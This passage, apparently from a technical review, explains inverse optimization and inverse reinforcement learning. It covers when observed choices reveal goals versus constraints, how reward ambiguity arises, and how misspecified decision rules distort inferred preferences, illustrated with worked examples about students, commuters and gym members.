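The mixed-integer formulation has one yes-or-no variable for each unknown limit, so 20 limits give about a million possible patterns of active constraints. In *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs*, Buchheim and Duer (2026) ask whether we could avoid this kind of search. In their problem, A is known, and the objective and the limits both depend linearly on a shared list of unknown parameters. They ask only whether any values of these parameters make a given decision optimal.

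The answer depends on how we write the forward problem. In standard form, the constraints are equations and every variable must be at least zero. The observed decision shows which variables are zero, and so which inequalities are active. The remaining conditions are linear, so we can check them efficiently. In natural form, where the constraints are written as Ax ≤ b, the inverse problem is NP-hard.

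We can turn natural form into standard form by adding a variable for the room left under each limit, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. If we don't know b, we don't know how much room was left, so we have observed only part of the decision. Buchheim and Duer prove that the standard-form problem is also NP-hard when decisions are partly observed, even when just one variable is fixed. For the working student, we don't know whether six hours of work was the most the employer would allow.

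If the objective θ and every constraint bound in b could vary independently, deciding whether an explanation exists would be trivial, because we could make any constraint active and take its normal as the objective. Restricting how they vary makes the problem difficult, but we need such restrictions to tell goals from constraints.

### Shared constraints and different preferences

People who live under the same rules often want different things, so one person's choice can reveal an option that another had but didn't take. Suppose two students have the same job and the same course. One chooses 6 hours of work and 4 of study, and the other chooses no work and 10 hours of study. If they face the same constraints, each could have done what the other did. So we can infer, without knowing any of the limits, that the first student values an hour of work at least as much as an hour of study, and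 the second values it at most as much.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, build a method on this assumption. The analyst has a mixed set of paths from several types of people and must specify the number of types. The algorithm estimates how likely each path is to come from each type, then updates each type's preferences. It then considers the places that nobody visited and forbids one if doing so makes the observed paths sufficiently more probable.

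In a simulated 6 × 6 grid, one type of traveller preferred grass, the other preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. From ten paths from each type, the method identified the water tiles and each type's main preference. It also wrongly marked several dry tiles as forbidden because no one had visited them. Both types also disliked water, so the experiment couldn't test whether the method can tell a ban from a shared dislike. Shah and colleagues warn that if the threshold for forbidding a tile is too low, the method will treat tiles that people merely dislike as forbidden.

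On a 5 × 5 grid, the mean squared error in the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume only one type of person. But modeling separate preferences seems to explain little of this improvement. The researchers also ran their own method on mixed data with one type instead of two, averaging the results over 50 runs.

| Measure | One type | Two types |
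|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error in the constraints | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
| Share of forbidden tiles found | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Share of inferred bans that were correct | 85.7% | 86.9% |

These differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

Methods often infer too many constraints even when the reward is known. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared four methods in grid worlds and found that the inferred constraints usually covered more than the true ones, although most of the methods learned to behave much like the expert. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) describes an approach that goes further and treats everything unseen as unsafe, so the learner may only mix demonstrated behaviours. This avoids inferring a constraint, but it also rules out every safe option that no demonstrator needed.

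### Options the person never considered

Economists study a similar problem in which the unknown constraint is the set of options a person considers. Someone may not choose an option because they dislike it or because they never thought of it. Manski (1977), in *The Structure of Random Utility Models*, writes the probability of a choice as a sum over all the sets of options the person might be considering. Each term is the probability that the person considers that set multiplied by the probability that they choose the option from it.

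Suppose 20% of commuters cycle to work. Perhaps everyone has considered cycling and 20% prefer it, or 40% have considered it and half of those prefer it. If a campaign made everyone consider cycling without changing how much they like it, the share of cyclists would stay at 20% in the first case. In the second, it would rise to 50%, provided the people who hadn't considered cycling have the same tastes as those who had. Like raising Ana's speed limit, the campaign changes the available options but not the goal.

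*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) shows that we can sometimes separate preference from attention without observing what people notice. It assumes that if a person hasn't noticed an option, removing it doesn't change which other options they notice. Suppose a student who could work in a library, in a bar or as a tutor chooses the library, but chooses tutoring when the bar job is removed. Removing the bar job changed the choice, so the student must have noticed the bar job when choosing the library, and must therefore prefer the library to the bar.

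If this student later takes a bar job when a library job is also available, we can conclude that they overlooked the library job, as long as their preferences haven't changed and they choose the best option they notice. (If they sometimes choose badly among the options they notice, that is a third possible explanation.) But we still can't say whether they prefer the library to tutoring, because they may have overlooked tutoring when they chose the library, or overlooked the library when they chose tutoring.

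## How does this compare with the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a sequence of choices, which we can rewrite as a single decision in a linear program. IRL then becomes an inverse optimization problem, and a normal cone describes the ambiguity of the reward.

### A sequence of choices as one decision

Suppose a person is either rested or tired each evening and chooses to go out or stay in. Going out leaves them tired the next evening, and staying in leaves them rested. They start rested, and their discount factor γ is 0.5, so each evening's reward counts half as much as the previous evening's.

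The occupancy measure μ records how often each combination of a state s and an action a occurs, with later evenings counting for less:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. If the person goes out whenever they are rested and stays in whenever they are tired, the two kinds of evening alternate. The occupancy measure is then 2/3 for going out while rested and 1/3 for staying in while tired.

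If r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, the person's total discounted reward is rᵀμ, apart from the factor 1 − γ. So μ takes the place of the decision x, and r takes the place of θ. No entry of μ can be negative, and each state s′ has a flow equation,

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = (1 − γ)ν(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a)μ(s, a),

where ν(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving there from s after action a. In the example, the person is tired only after an evening out, so the weight on being tired (1/3) is half the weight on going out (2/3).

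Every μ that meets these constraints comes from some policy. To find the policy's probability of taking an action in a state, we divide μ's entry for that state and action by the state's total. We can also add safety limits, as long as they apply on average. For instance, a rule against going out on more than a quarter of evenings caps the total weight on going out at 1/4.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

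In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour work out every reward under which an observed μ is optimal. If the person optimizes exactly, these rewards form the normal cone at μ. An observer can change a compatible reward in any of these ways and μ will still be optimal:

- Potential shaping, which comes from the flow equations. The observer picks any function η of the state and adds η(s) − γE[η(s′)] to the reward, where s′ is the next state.
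- Lower rewards for actions the person never takes, which come from the non-negativity constraints.
- Higher rewards for whatever an active safety limit restricts.

Non-negativity constraints and safety limits are inequalities, so their multipliers can't be negative and the reward can change in only one direction. A flow equation can have a multiplier of either sign, so potential shaping can change the reward in either direction.

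Suppose Dana gains 2 from an evening out but loses 6 each evening she is tired. Eli loses 1 from an evening out and doesn't mind being tired. Going out today makes Dana tired tomorrow, and that loss of 6 counts as 3 today, so an outing is worth 2 − 3 = −1 to her overall. An outing is also worth −1 to Eli, so both always stay in. Potential shaping with η(rested) = 0 and η(tired) = −6 turns Eli's rewards into Dana's.

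Since neither of them goes out, the observer could also lower Eli's reward for an outing from −1 to −100. If someone else went out exactly as often as a rule allowed, the observer could raise that person's reward for outings without limit.

Traffic planners who infer road costs from drivers' routes face the same ambiguity as in potential shaping. If they add five minutes to every road into a town and subtract five from every road out of it, every route between two other places takes the same time as before. Chan and colleagues point out that the ambiguity of scale in θ is a milder problem, but normalizing θ to remove it would not help us tell Dana from Eli.

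### What random choice reveals

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give an example with one state and two actions, which have rewards of 0 and 2. An exact optimizer always takes the second action, and would still take it if that action's reward were 0.1 or 200, so the observer learns only which action is better.

Under entropy-regularized choice, the person maximizes their expected reward plus the entropy of their choices, −Σ μ(a) log μ(a), which is largest when they take all actions equally often. This can model inconsistent behaviour by making the probability of each action proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. With rewards of 0 and 2, the person takes the two actions with frequencies of about 0.12 and 0.88. The logarithm of the ratio of the larger frequency to the smaller is 2, so the observer recovers the exact difference between the rewards.

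This information is lost under exact optimality because the person always takes the better action, whatever the size of its advantage. If choice is random in this way, the frequency of the better action rises smoothly with its advantage. The person also takes every action some of the time, so no non-negativity constraint is active. Without safety limits, potential shaping is the only ambiguity that remains. Dana and Eli would both go out on 27% of evenings, from which we can infer that an outing is worth −1 to each of them overall, but not why.

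A safety limit can hide the difference between the rewards again. Suppose the person may take the second action at most 75% of the time. With rewards of 0 and 2, they now choose it exactly that often. The logarithm of 0.75/0.25 is 1.10, so an observer who knows about the limit can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10. Raising the second reward to 200 wouldn't change the person's behavior. An observer who doesn't know about the limit would conclude that the difference is exactly 1.10. If someone then removed the limit, this observer would still expect the person to choose the second action 75% of the time, but they would actually choose it 88% of the time.

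The information also depends on the choice rule the observer assumes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the entropy with −½ Σ μ(a)², which also favours spreading choices evenly. Under this rule, a person with rewards of 0 and 2 always takes the second action, and any difference of 1 or more has the same effect. The table shows what frequencies of 25% and 75% imply under different assumptions.

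| Assumed choice rule | Difference if there is no cap | Difference if there is a cap of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimization | 0 | 0 or more |
| Entropy | 1.10 | 1.10 or more |
| Sum of squares | 0.5 | 0.5 or more |

We can't tell from these frequencies which rule is right, because all of the rules can produce them. Similarly, for longer sequences of choices, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that an entropy-regularized model can explain any policy that gives every action a positive probability. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the person chooses as the model assumes.

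Even with the right rule, the observer has to know the weight on entropy. A frequency of 88% fits a difference of 2 if the weight is 1, but a difference of 20 if the weight is 10. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route and activity choice, notes that rescaling the reward may be undetectable if the noise is rescaled to match.

Random choice can reveal strength of preference in other kinds of data too. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) compares people who always pick the better of two courses of action with people who sometimes make mistakes. If mistakes are more common when the values are close, and follow the same exponential rule, the noisy comparisons reveal how much better one option is, while error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the options.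 Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

With limited data, large differences are hard to measure. If one action is better by 5, the person takes the worse one 0.7% of the time, and if it is better by 10, 0.005% of the time. In either case, the worse action could easily never appear in a hundred choices. For a similar reason, the bound in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) on the error in the estimated reward grows with the inverse of the smallest action probability.

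### How many rewards fit one policy

IRL researchers recognized the ambiguity early. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) described all the rewards that make a given policy optimal, assuming that the person optimizes exactly and that rewards depend only on the state. For someone who stays in every evening, these are all the rewards for which being rested is at least as good as being tired. To choose among such rewards, Ng and Russell maximized the advantage of the observed actions over the alternatives, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards.

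In the example, if each reward must lie between −1 and 1, this rule selects 1 for being rested and −1 for being tired when the weight on the penalty is below 1. When the weight is above 1, it selects zero for both. The person's behaviour gives us no reason to prefer a weight below 1 to one above it.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found all the rewards that fit a policy under entropy-regularized choice. For any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes π optimal and v(s) the person's total value from state s onwards:

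r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where λ is the weight on entropy. The policy determines the first term, and the rest is potential shaping. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the policy contains only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. So n unknowns remain. In the evening example, there are four rewards and the policy gives two numbers. One of the two remaining unknowns is a constant that we could add to every reward without consequence. The other is how unpleasant it is to be tired.

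To get a single answer, the observer must choose v or add some other assumption. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods in effect assume that v is constant, so the person ignores the future. For the evening data, this gives Eli's rewards, up to a constant. Economists call the same problem dynamic discrete choice, and often fix the reward of one action in every state. If we set the reward for staying in to zero, whether the person is rested or tired, we get Eli's rewards again. Dana's rewards don't meet this condition, because she loses 6 on a tired evening even if she stays in.

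*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the policy depends only on differences between the values of actions in the same state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) adds that the ambiguity comes from the model, not from any particular estimator. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where we can also change the reward freely on events with zero probability.

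Recovering a person's reward can be harder when their best choice depends on what someone else does, which is the case *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* studies. If the observer sees only one fixed pair of policies, it may be impossible to recover the exact reward, or even to find a substitute that comes arbitrarily close to predicting the person's best responses.

### Observing more than one environment

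Suppose events in Dana and Eli's town start earlier, so that going out no longer makes anyone tired. Under entropy-regularized choice, Dana now goes out on 88% of evenings, because an outing is worth 2 to her. Eli still goes out on 27%. By comparing the two periods, we can work out that Dana loses 6 when she is tired and Eli loses nothing.

Cao and colleagues prove that two policies are enough to identify the reward up to a constant if they come from people with the same reward and the only shaping terms their environments share are constants. The environments can differ in their dynamics or discount factor. If Dana became more impatient and γ fell from 0.5 to 0.2, an outing would be worth 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.8 to her, and she would go out on 69% of evenings.

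The environments must also differ enough for the estimate to be reliable. Suppose γ falls only from 0.5 to 0.49. To find the penalty for being tired, we divide the change in the value of an outing by 0.01, so an error of 0.1 in that change becomes an error of 10 in the penalty. If γ instead falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the same error becomes about 0.33.

A known deadline can reduce the ambiguity in the same way as a second environment. If nothing after the last evening matters to Dana, she goes out with a probability of 88% on that evening and 27% on the earlier ones, while Eli's probability stays at 27%. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which such changes identify the reward up to a constant. The reward for each action must be the same at every step, the observer must know the value of ending in each state, and different actions must lead to sufficiently different amounts of time in each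 state. The last condition fails if the states follow a fixed rotation, such as alternating day and night shifts. The observer could then add c to every reward on day shifts and subtract c/γ from every reward on night shifts without changing any decision.

### Which ambiguity matters for which use

If we only want to recommend the best policy to Dana in her original environment, we don't need to know whether she is like Eli. Skalse and colleagues generalize this into a test. The data are sufficient for answering a practical question if every reward that would produce them gives the same answer to that question.

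Observing a complete optimal policy is enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment, but not to rank the alternatives. Suppose three jobs have rewards of 3, 2 and 1. An exact optimizer always takes the first, so we can't tell which of the other two is better. Someone who follows the entropy rule takes them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, which reveals the whole order. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that entropy-regularized behaviour reveals how all policies rank in the environment where we observed it, while exactly optimal behaviour does not guarantee this in any environment with more than one state or more than two actions.

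Neither kind of behaviour guarantees correct decisions in a new environment, partly because a reward may depend on what happens after an action. Suppose a bus is early half the time. One commuter gets a reward of 10 if it is early and 0 if it is late, and another gets 5 either way, so the bus is worth 5 to both on average. If the bus starts arriving early 90% of the time, its average worth rises to 9 for the first commuter but stays at 5 for the second. If walking is worth 7 to both, the first will now take the bus and the second will still walk.

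Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny change in the dynamics can make the learned reward as wrong as their distance measure allows. The bus example suggests why. A reward of 1,000 for an early bus and −990 for a late one also averages 5 when the chances are equal. If the chance of an early bus increases from 50% to 51%, the average rises to 24.9.

They prove a similar result for the discount factor. Someone who gains 2,999 from an evening out and loses 6,000 when tired would behave like Dana and Eli at γ = 0.5, since 2,999 − 0.5 × 6,000 = −1. At γ = 0.49, an outing would be worth 59 to that person. These theorems concern the worst case over all possible rewards, and background knowledge can rule out such extremes. If we know that the loss from being tired is at most 10, lowering γ from 0.5 to 0.49 can change the value of an outing by at most 0.1.

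People may not discount by a constant factor. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt). Their example is a gym membership with k = 1. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit at the step after that is 30. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. After joining, the person values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and would rather go home. The person may stick to the plan, join and then give up, or foresee giving up and never join.

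Skalse and Abate analyse noisy versions of all three types of person. They prove that in nearly all environments with a bounded number of steps, a person's behaviour leaves their reward too ambiguous for us to work out what they would do if they discounted the next step differently. This matters if we want to advise someone based on what they would choose if they were more patient.

### What transfer requires

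Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ask when every compatible reward will predict the right behaviour after any small change in the dynamics and any change in the safety limits. They prove that, under entropy regularization and similar rules, this requires the observer to have identified the reward up to a constant. The main step is to find two sets of dynamics, both close to the original, whose only common shaping terms are constants. When the safety limits are too loose to bind, any reward that predicts correctly under both sets must equal the true reward plus a constant.

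With more than one state and no restrictions on the reward, a single environment is never enough to achieve this. Less ambitious kinds of transfer may have weaker requirements. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that behaviour from environments with linearly independent transition matrices guarantees transfer, even if that behaviour doesn't fully identify the reward.

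The observer can also secure transfer by restricting the reward in advance. Suppose the reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the columns of a matrix Φ list their values for every state and action. Let the columns of Ξ be the shaping terms, one for each state, together with the costs that the safety limits restrict. The reward is exactly identifiable if

rank [Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ,

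which means that no nonzero combination of features is also a combination of shaping terms and safety costs.

This condition guarantees a unique answer, but not that the restriction is true. In the evening example, if we assume that the reward is a fixed amount per outing, the condition holds and the data give −1. If we instead assume a fixed amount per tired evening, the condition also holds and the data give −2. Both models fit Dana's behaviour perfectly. Once outings stop being tiring, the first predicts that she will go out on 27% of evenings and the second predicts 50%, but she actually goes out on 88%. A model with both features could represent Dana's true reward, but it doesn't meet the condition. If a rule caps the number of outings, even the first model doesn't meet the condition, because its only feature is the number of outings, which the cap restricts.

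Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested their results on a 6 × 6 grid with rewards in two cells and limits on the time spent in two areas. They learned rewards from the expert's exact frequencies and used them to predict behaviour with and without the limits. In one version they allowed rewards only in the 20 cells along the edge, which satisfies the rank condition, and in the other they allowed rewards in all 36 cells, which doesn't. Each error in the table is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true frequencies.

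| Cells that may have rewards | Did the model include the limits? | Error with the limits | Error without the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| 36 | Yes | <0.001 | 0.021 |
| 20 | No | 0.095 | 0.24 |
| 36 | No | 0.009 | 0.28 |

When the model left out the limits, the more flexible rewards reproduced their effect well, with an error of only 0.009. But those rewards gave the worst predictions once the limits were removed, because they still discouraged the expert from entering the two areas.

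Imitating behaviour in the original environment is a more modest goal, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how much data is enough for it. Suppose there are 20 features with values between -1 and 1, the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, and γ = 0.9. Then about 21,400 records of 42 steps each are enough to guarantee, with 95% probability, a policy whose value under the true objective is within 0.1 of the expert's. The guarantee holds even if the learned reward is not the true one.

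### Matching the concepts

| Inverse optimization | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Decision x | Occupancy measure μ |
| Objective θ | Reward function r |
| Constraints Ax ≤ b | Flow equations, non-negativity and safety limits |
| Normal cone at x | Rewards that make an exact optimizer's policy optimal |
| Zero objective, which fits any decision | Constant reward, which fits any exact optimizer |
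| Adding a multiple of an equality constraint's normal to θ | Potential shaping |
| Decisions in varied situations | Policies under varied dynamics or discount factors |
| Choosing the incenter or the objective closest to a guess | Choosing the largest margin or fixing one action's reward |

The most obvious difference between inverse optimization and IRL is the time horizon. In the working student's problem, a schedule's value depends only on the schedule itself. In IRL, an action can be attractive because of its immediate reward or because of the states it leads to, and potential shaping moves value between the two.

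IRL researchers can also learn about the feasible set from the dynamics. Cao and colleagues point out that an observer who sees every action in every state often enough can estimate the transition probabilities from the same records used to estimate the policy. The working student's diary gives no such information about the employer's limit.

Researchers in the two fields often treat noise in opposite ways. In inverse optimization, they treat decision-space noise as error and try to average it out, whereas in entropy-regularized IRL they use the randomness to measure strength of preference. Suppose someone always takes the better of two actions, but an observer records the wrong one 12% of the time. Entropy-regularized IRL would give a reward difference of about 2, whether the true difference was 0.1 or 200. Objective-space noise is closer to the IRL view, since choice frequencies are informative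 there too.

Constraints have been central to inverse optimization from the beginning, but many IRL models include no constraints other than the dynamics. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that a reward learned from travel records can include the effects of beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. For example, a commuter who drives because no train runs early enough would appear to dislike trains.

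## What if the person is not optimizing?

Every result so far assumes a decision rule, which describes how a person gets from what they want to what they do. The rule was usually exact optimization, sometimes with errors or randomness added. Under a different rule, the same behaviour can imply different goals. If the working student picks the best available schedule, then choosing (6, 4) means an hour of study is worth something between nothing and an hour of work to them. If they copy a flatmate's schedule, we learn nothing about θ from the choice. If they always pick the worst schedule, they must dislike both activities, and dislike work at least as much as study.

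### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the decision rule a planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R), so it contains all of the person's biases and skill. An observer who knows the policy perfectly but not the planner cannot rule out any reward, because for any policy there is a planner that returns that policy whatever the reward.

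The table shows some of the pairs that fit a person who stays in every evening. As before, going out makes them tired the next evening, and the discount factor is 0.5.

| Decision rule | Reward | Would going out be better for them? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes today's reward | 1 for staying in, 0 for going out | No |
| Minimizes today's reward | −1 for staying in, 0 for going out | Yes |
| Stays in whatever the reward | 0 for everything | No difference |
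| Looks ahead correctly | 2 for going out, −6 for being tired | No |
| Looks ahead, but expects tiredness to be twice as bad as it is | 2 for going out, −3 for being tired | Yes |

Dana and Eli, who had different rewards but the same decision rule, stopped behaving alike once outings were no longer tiring. But observing more environments doesn't always help when the decision rule is unknown, because someone who maximizes R and someone who minimizes −R behave identically in every environment.

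This matters to anyone who wants to act on the person's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy a helper follows, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss. Suppose the helper chooses once between two actions, each with a reward between −1 and 1. The wrong choice can lose as much as 2, and tossing a coin can still lead to an expected loss of 1.

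### Does simplicity help?

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner–reward pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Their argument has three parts:

- No pair can be much simpler than the policy, because a short extra instruction (apply the planner to the reward) turns any pair into the policy.
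- The first three pairs in the table take only a few more instructions than the policy itself. For example, we can write "the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does, and the planner maximizes it". They are therefore close to the simplest pairs possible.
- Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions, so the true pair and its exact opposite are about equally complex.

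They also conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable is more complex than these. It has to specify the size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate or for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so the policy alone doesn't seem to settle what counts as a bias. This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. Human behaviour is very complex, and if goals and biases produce it, the shortest program for the behaviour might work by computing those goals and biases. The reasonable pair would then be among the simplest too.

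Another objection is that pairs described as "about equally complex" can still differ greatly in probability. A simplicity prior typically halves a pair's probability for every extra bit of program, so a 20-bit difference makes one pair about a million times more probable than another. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, complained that the constant in the submitted version could be large and asked for an upper bound, but expected the central claim to hold.

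This objection has some force against the pairs built from the policy, but less against the reversed pair. We can describe a driver as maximizing a quantity or as minimizing its negative, and the two descriptions are equally long. So simplicity gives us no reason to think that the quantity a person maximizes is good for them rather than bad. We think it is good because we assume that people mostly try to get what they want.

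Physicists face a similar ambiguity, since they could explain all of history with a "law" that lists every event. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the same paper, points out that if two theories always make the same predictions, no data will change their relative probability. This does little harm in physics, because either theory can be used for prediction. But two theories of a person's preferences aren't interchangeable if one implies that we should encourage the person to go out and the other that we should leave them alone.

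### Assumptions and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people must already share such assumptions, because people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes.

The weak assumption that people usually choose what they prefer can rule out a lot, including a person who always minimizes their reward. But it still allows for someone who chooses well in most matters and always overestimates how tired they will be. To find that bias, we have to model it or get evidence from somewhere other than the evenings themselves.

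For example, the person who joins a gym and then gives up may be discounting hyperbolically, or they may discount exponentially and simply enjoy being a member. Skalse and Abate note in their work on non-exponential discounting that exponential discounting is the only kind under which a person's plans never change just because time passes. If the person told us on joining that they were going to exercise, and we believed them, this would favour hyperbolic discounting. But self-reports can be unreliable, because even the order of the questions can change what people say about their values.

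Knowing more about the brain would not remove the need for assumptions either. In an online discussion, Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of someone's brain would help, and guessed that it would not unless we also had a way to read preferences from it. Still, interviews and brain data can narrow the possibilities once we accept some rule for interpreting them. Some rules may be more reasonable than others, even though the theorem shows that behaviour can't supply the rule.

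Researchers have also tried to learn the decision rule from data. Experiments that learned the rule and the reward in separate steps ran into significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate. They also cite a 2021 study by Chan, Critch and Dragan, in which a wrong decision model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced those errors.

### Which wrong rules are harmless?

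An assumed rule need not be exactly right if its errors don't affect the conclusion. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, make this precise. Suppose the analyst assumes the rule f but the person follows g. Then f is ε-robust to g if every reward the analyst could infer from the person's behaviour is within a distance ε of the true reward. The same bound must hold when the person does follow f, and f must be able to produce every policy that g produces.

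The distance between two rewards is half the length of their difference, after removing the parts of each reward that don't affect how policies rank in the given environment, such as potential shaping, and scaling what remains to length 1. It is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

Skalse and Abate also work out which decision rules a person might actually follow that an analyst can mistake for the assumed one and still get certain things exactly right. One common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which an action's probability is proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is calculated as if all later choices will be optimal. Entropy-regularized choice differs slightly because its values account for later choices being random too.

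| Assumed rule | True rules it tolerates | What the learned reward gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimization | None | No guarantee |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any that take every action sometimes and the best actions most often | The best policies |
| Boltzmann rationality | Only Boltzmann rationality with a different β | The ranking of all policies |
| Entropy-regularized choice | Only the same rule with a different weight on entropy | The ranking of all policies |

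For example, suppose three jobs have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and someone takes them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality will correctly conclude that the first job is the best. But they will also conclude that the third is better than the second, and will recommend the wrong job if the first disappears.

These guarantees require the analyst to know the discount factor and the dynamics. If the analyst gets either wrong, however slightly, none of the standard rules is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. At a distance of 0.5, the two scaled rewards are 60° apart. The cause is the same as in the results on transfer to new environments, and knowing that rewards can't be huge would again limit the error.

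Small errors in the behaviour itself can also matter. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any decision rule that varies continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can make the inferred reward almost the opposite of the true one. Suppose a person follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and prefers one action to another by 0.01, so they choose it 50.25% of the time. If a quirk lowers this to 49.75%, the analyst will infer the opposite preference.

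Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on rewards close to zero, which may be unlikely in practice. If we know that one action is better by at least 1, the person must choose it at least 73% of the time, and their behaviour would have to change by 46 percentage points to look like the opposite preference. Getting a preference of 0.01 backwards also does little harm if the person really is almost indifferent. However, someone with strong preferences and a very low β would also choose almost at random, and the same mistake could harm them much more.

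### Imperfect decisions in inverse optimization

Most inverse optimization methods treat an imperfect decision as an optimal one plus noise, which works if the errors average to zero. Two other approaches allow for more systematic errors.

Aswani (2017), in *Statistics with Set-Valued Functions Applications to Inverse Approximate Optimization*, assumes that the person accepts any feasible decision whose value is within ε of the best, and that the observer records the chosen decision with an error. The paper aims to estimate both the objective θ and the shortfall ε.

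Older methods don't separate a person's shortfall from the optimum from errors in recording their behaviour. In Aswani's example, a person minimizes x² with x between −1 and 1 and accepts a shortfall of up to ε = 1, so every allowed value is acceptable. The recording error is uniformly distributed between −r and r. With unlimited data, the estimates of ε based on the KKT conditions and the variational inequality both exceed r/3. If r = 6, both estimates exceed 2, although the true value is 1. They grow without limit as r increases, even if the person's behaviour stays the same.

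Aswani's estimator instead minimizes

(1/N) Σᵢ d²(yᵢ, S(uᵢ, ε, θ) + W) + ε/N,

where S is the set of acceptable decisions in situation uᵢ, W is the known set of possible recording errors, and d is the distance from the record yᵢ to the nearest point that these two sets can produce together. A large enough ε would make almost any record fit, so the last term favours the smallest shortfall that explains the data. The estimates of ε and θ converge to their true values if no other objective explains the decisions with an equal or smaller shortfall, and if the person sometimes chooses decisions from every part of the acceptable set.

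The approach therefore allows for carelessness but not for a consistent bias. Suppose someone is most comfortable at 20°C but misreads the thermostat and always sets it between 21°C and 23°C. If discomfort is the squared distance from the ideal temperature, explaining these settings requires a shortfall of up to 9 with an ideal of 20°C, but only up to 1 with an ideal of 22°C. The estimator would return 22°C, because that makes the person look more rational. If the true ideal were 20°C and the shortfall 9, Aswani's assumptions would require settings across the whole range from 17°C to 23°C.

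Kitaoka looks for an objective that improves on the person's decisions. In outperformance inverse optimization, the analyst defines every component of x so that more is better, and searches for non-negative weights θ whose best decision is at least as good as the observed one in every component. The loss is

max θᵀx over all feasible x − max θᵀx over feasible x that match or beat the observed decision in every component.

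Suppose the working student really worked 5.5 hours, studied for 4, and wasted half an hour. With θ = (3, 2), the best schedule is (6, 4), which has more work and as much study as the student's own, so the loss is zero. With θ = (1, 2), the best schedule is (0, 10), worth 20. The best schedule with at least 5.5 hours of work and 4 of study is (5.5, 4.5), worth 14.5, so the loss is 5.5. Minimizing the suboptimality loss, with weights that sum to 1, would give θ = (0.5, 0.5). Those weights make studying all day as good as (6, 4), so the analyst might recommend a schedule with no paid work.

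Kitaoka assumes that some weights always produce a single best decision at least as good as the person's. The paper proves that weights that do this for all N observations will fail in a new situation with a probability of order d/N, up to logarithmic factors. In five experiments with three optimization methods each, replacing the suboptimality loss with the new loss reduced the remaining shortfalls in 14 of 15 comparisons.

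This approach assumes that the person wastes opportunities but strikes the right balance between activities. Suppose the student chose (4, 6) but would have been happier with (6, 4). No feasible schedule improves on (4, 6) in one activity without reducing the other, so the method would treat the mistake as a preference. The approach also assumes that the list of components is complete. If the student valued the free half hour but the list left it out, the method would wrongly treat that time as wasted.

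We also can't infer what the person wants from a perfect score. Equal weights give zero loss for every schedule the student could choose, because any unfinished day can be filled with more study. Kitaoka proves that the same is true for a broad class of feasible sets.

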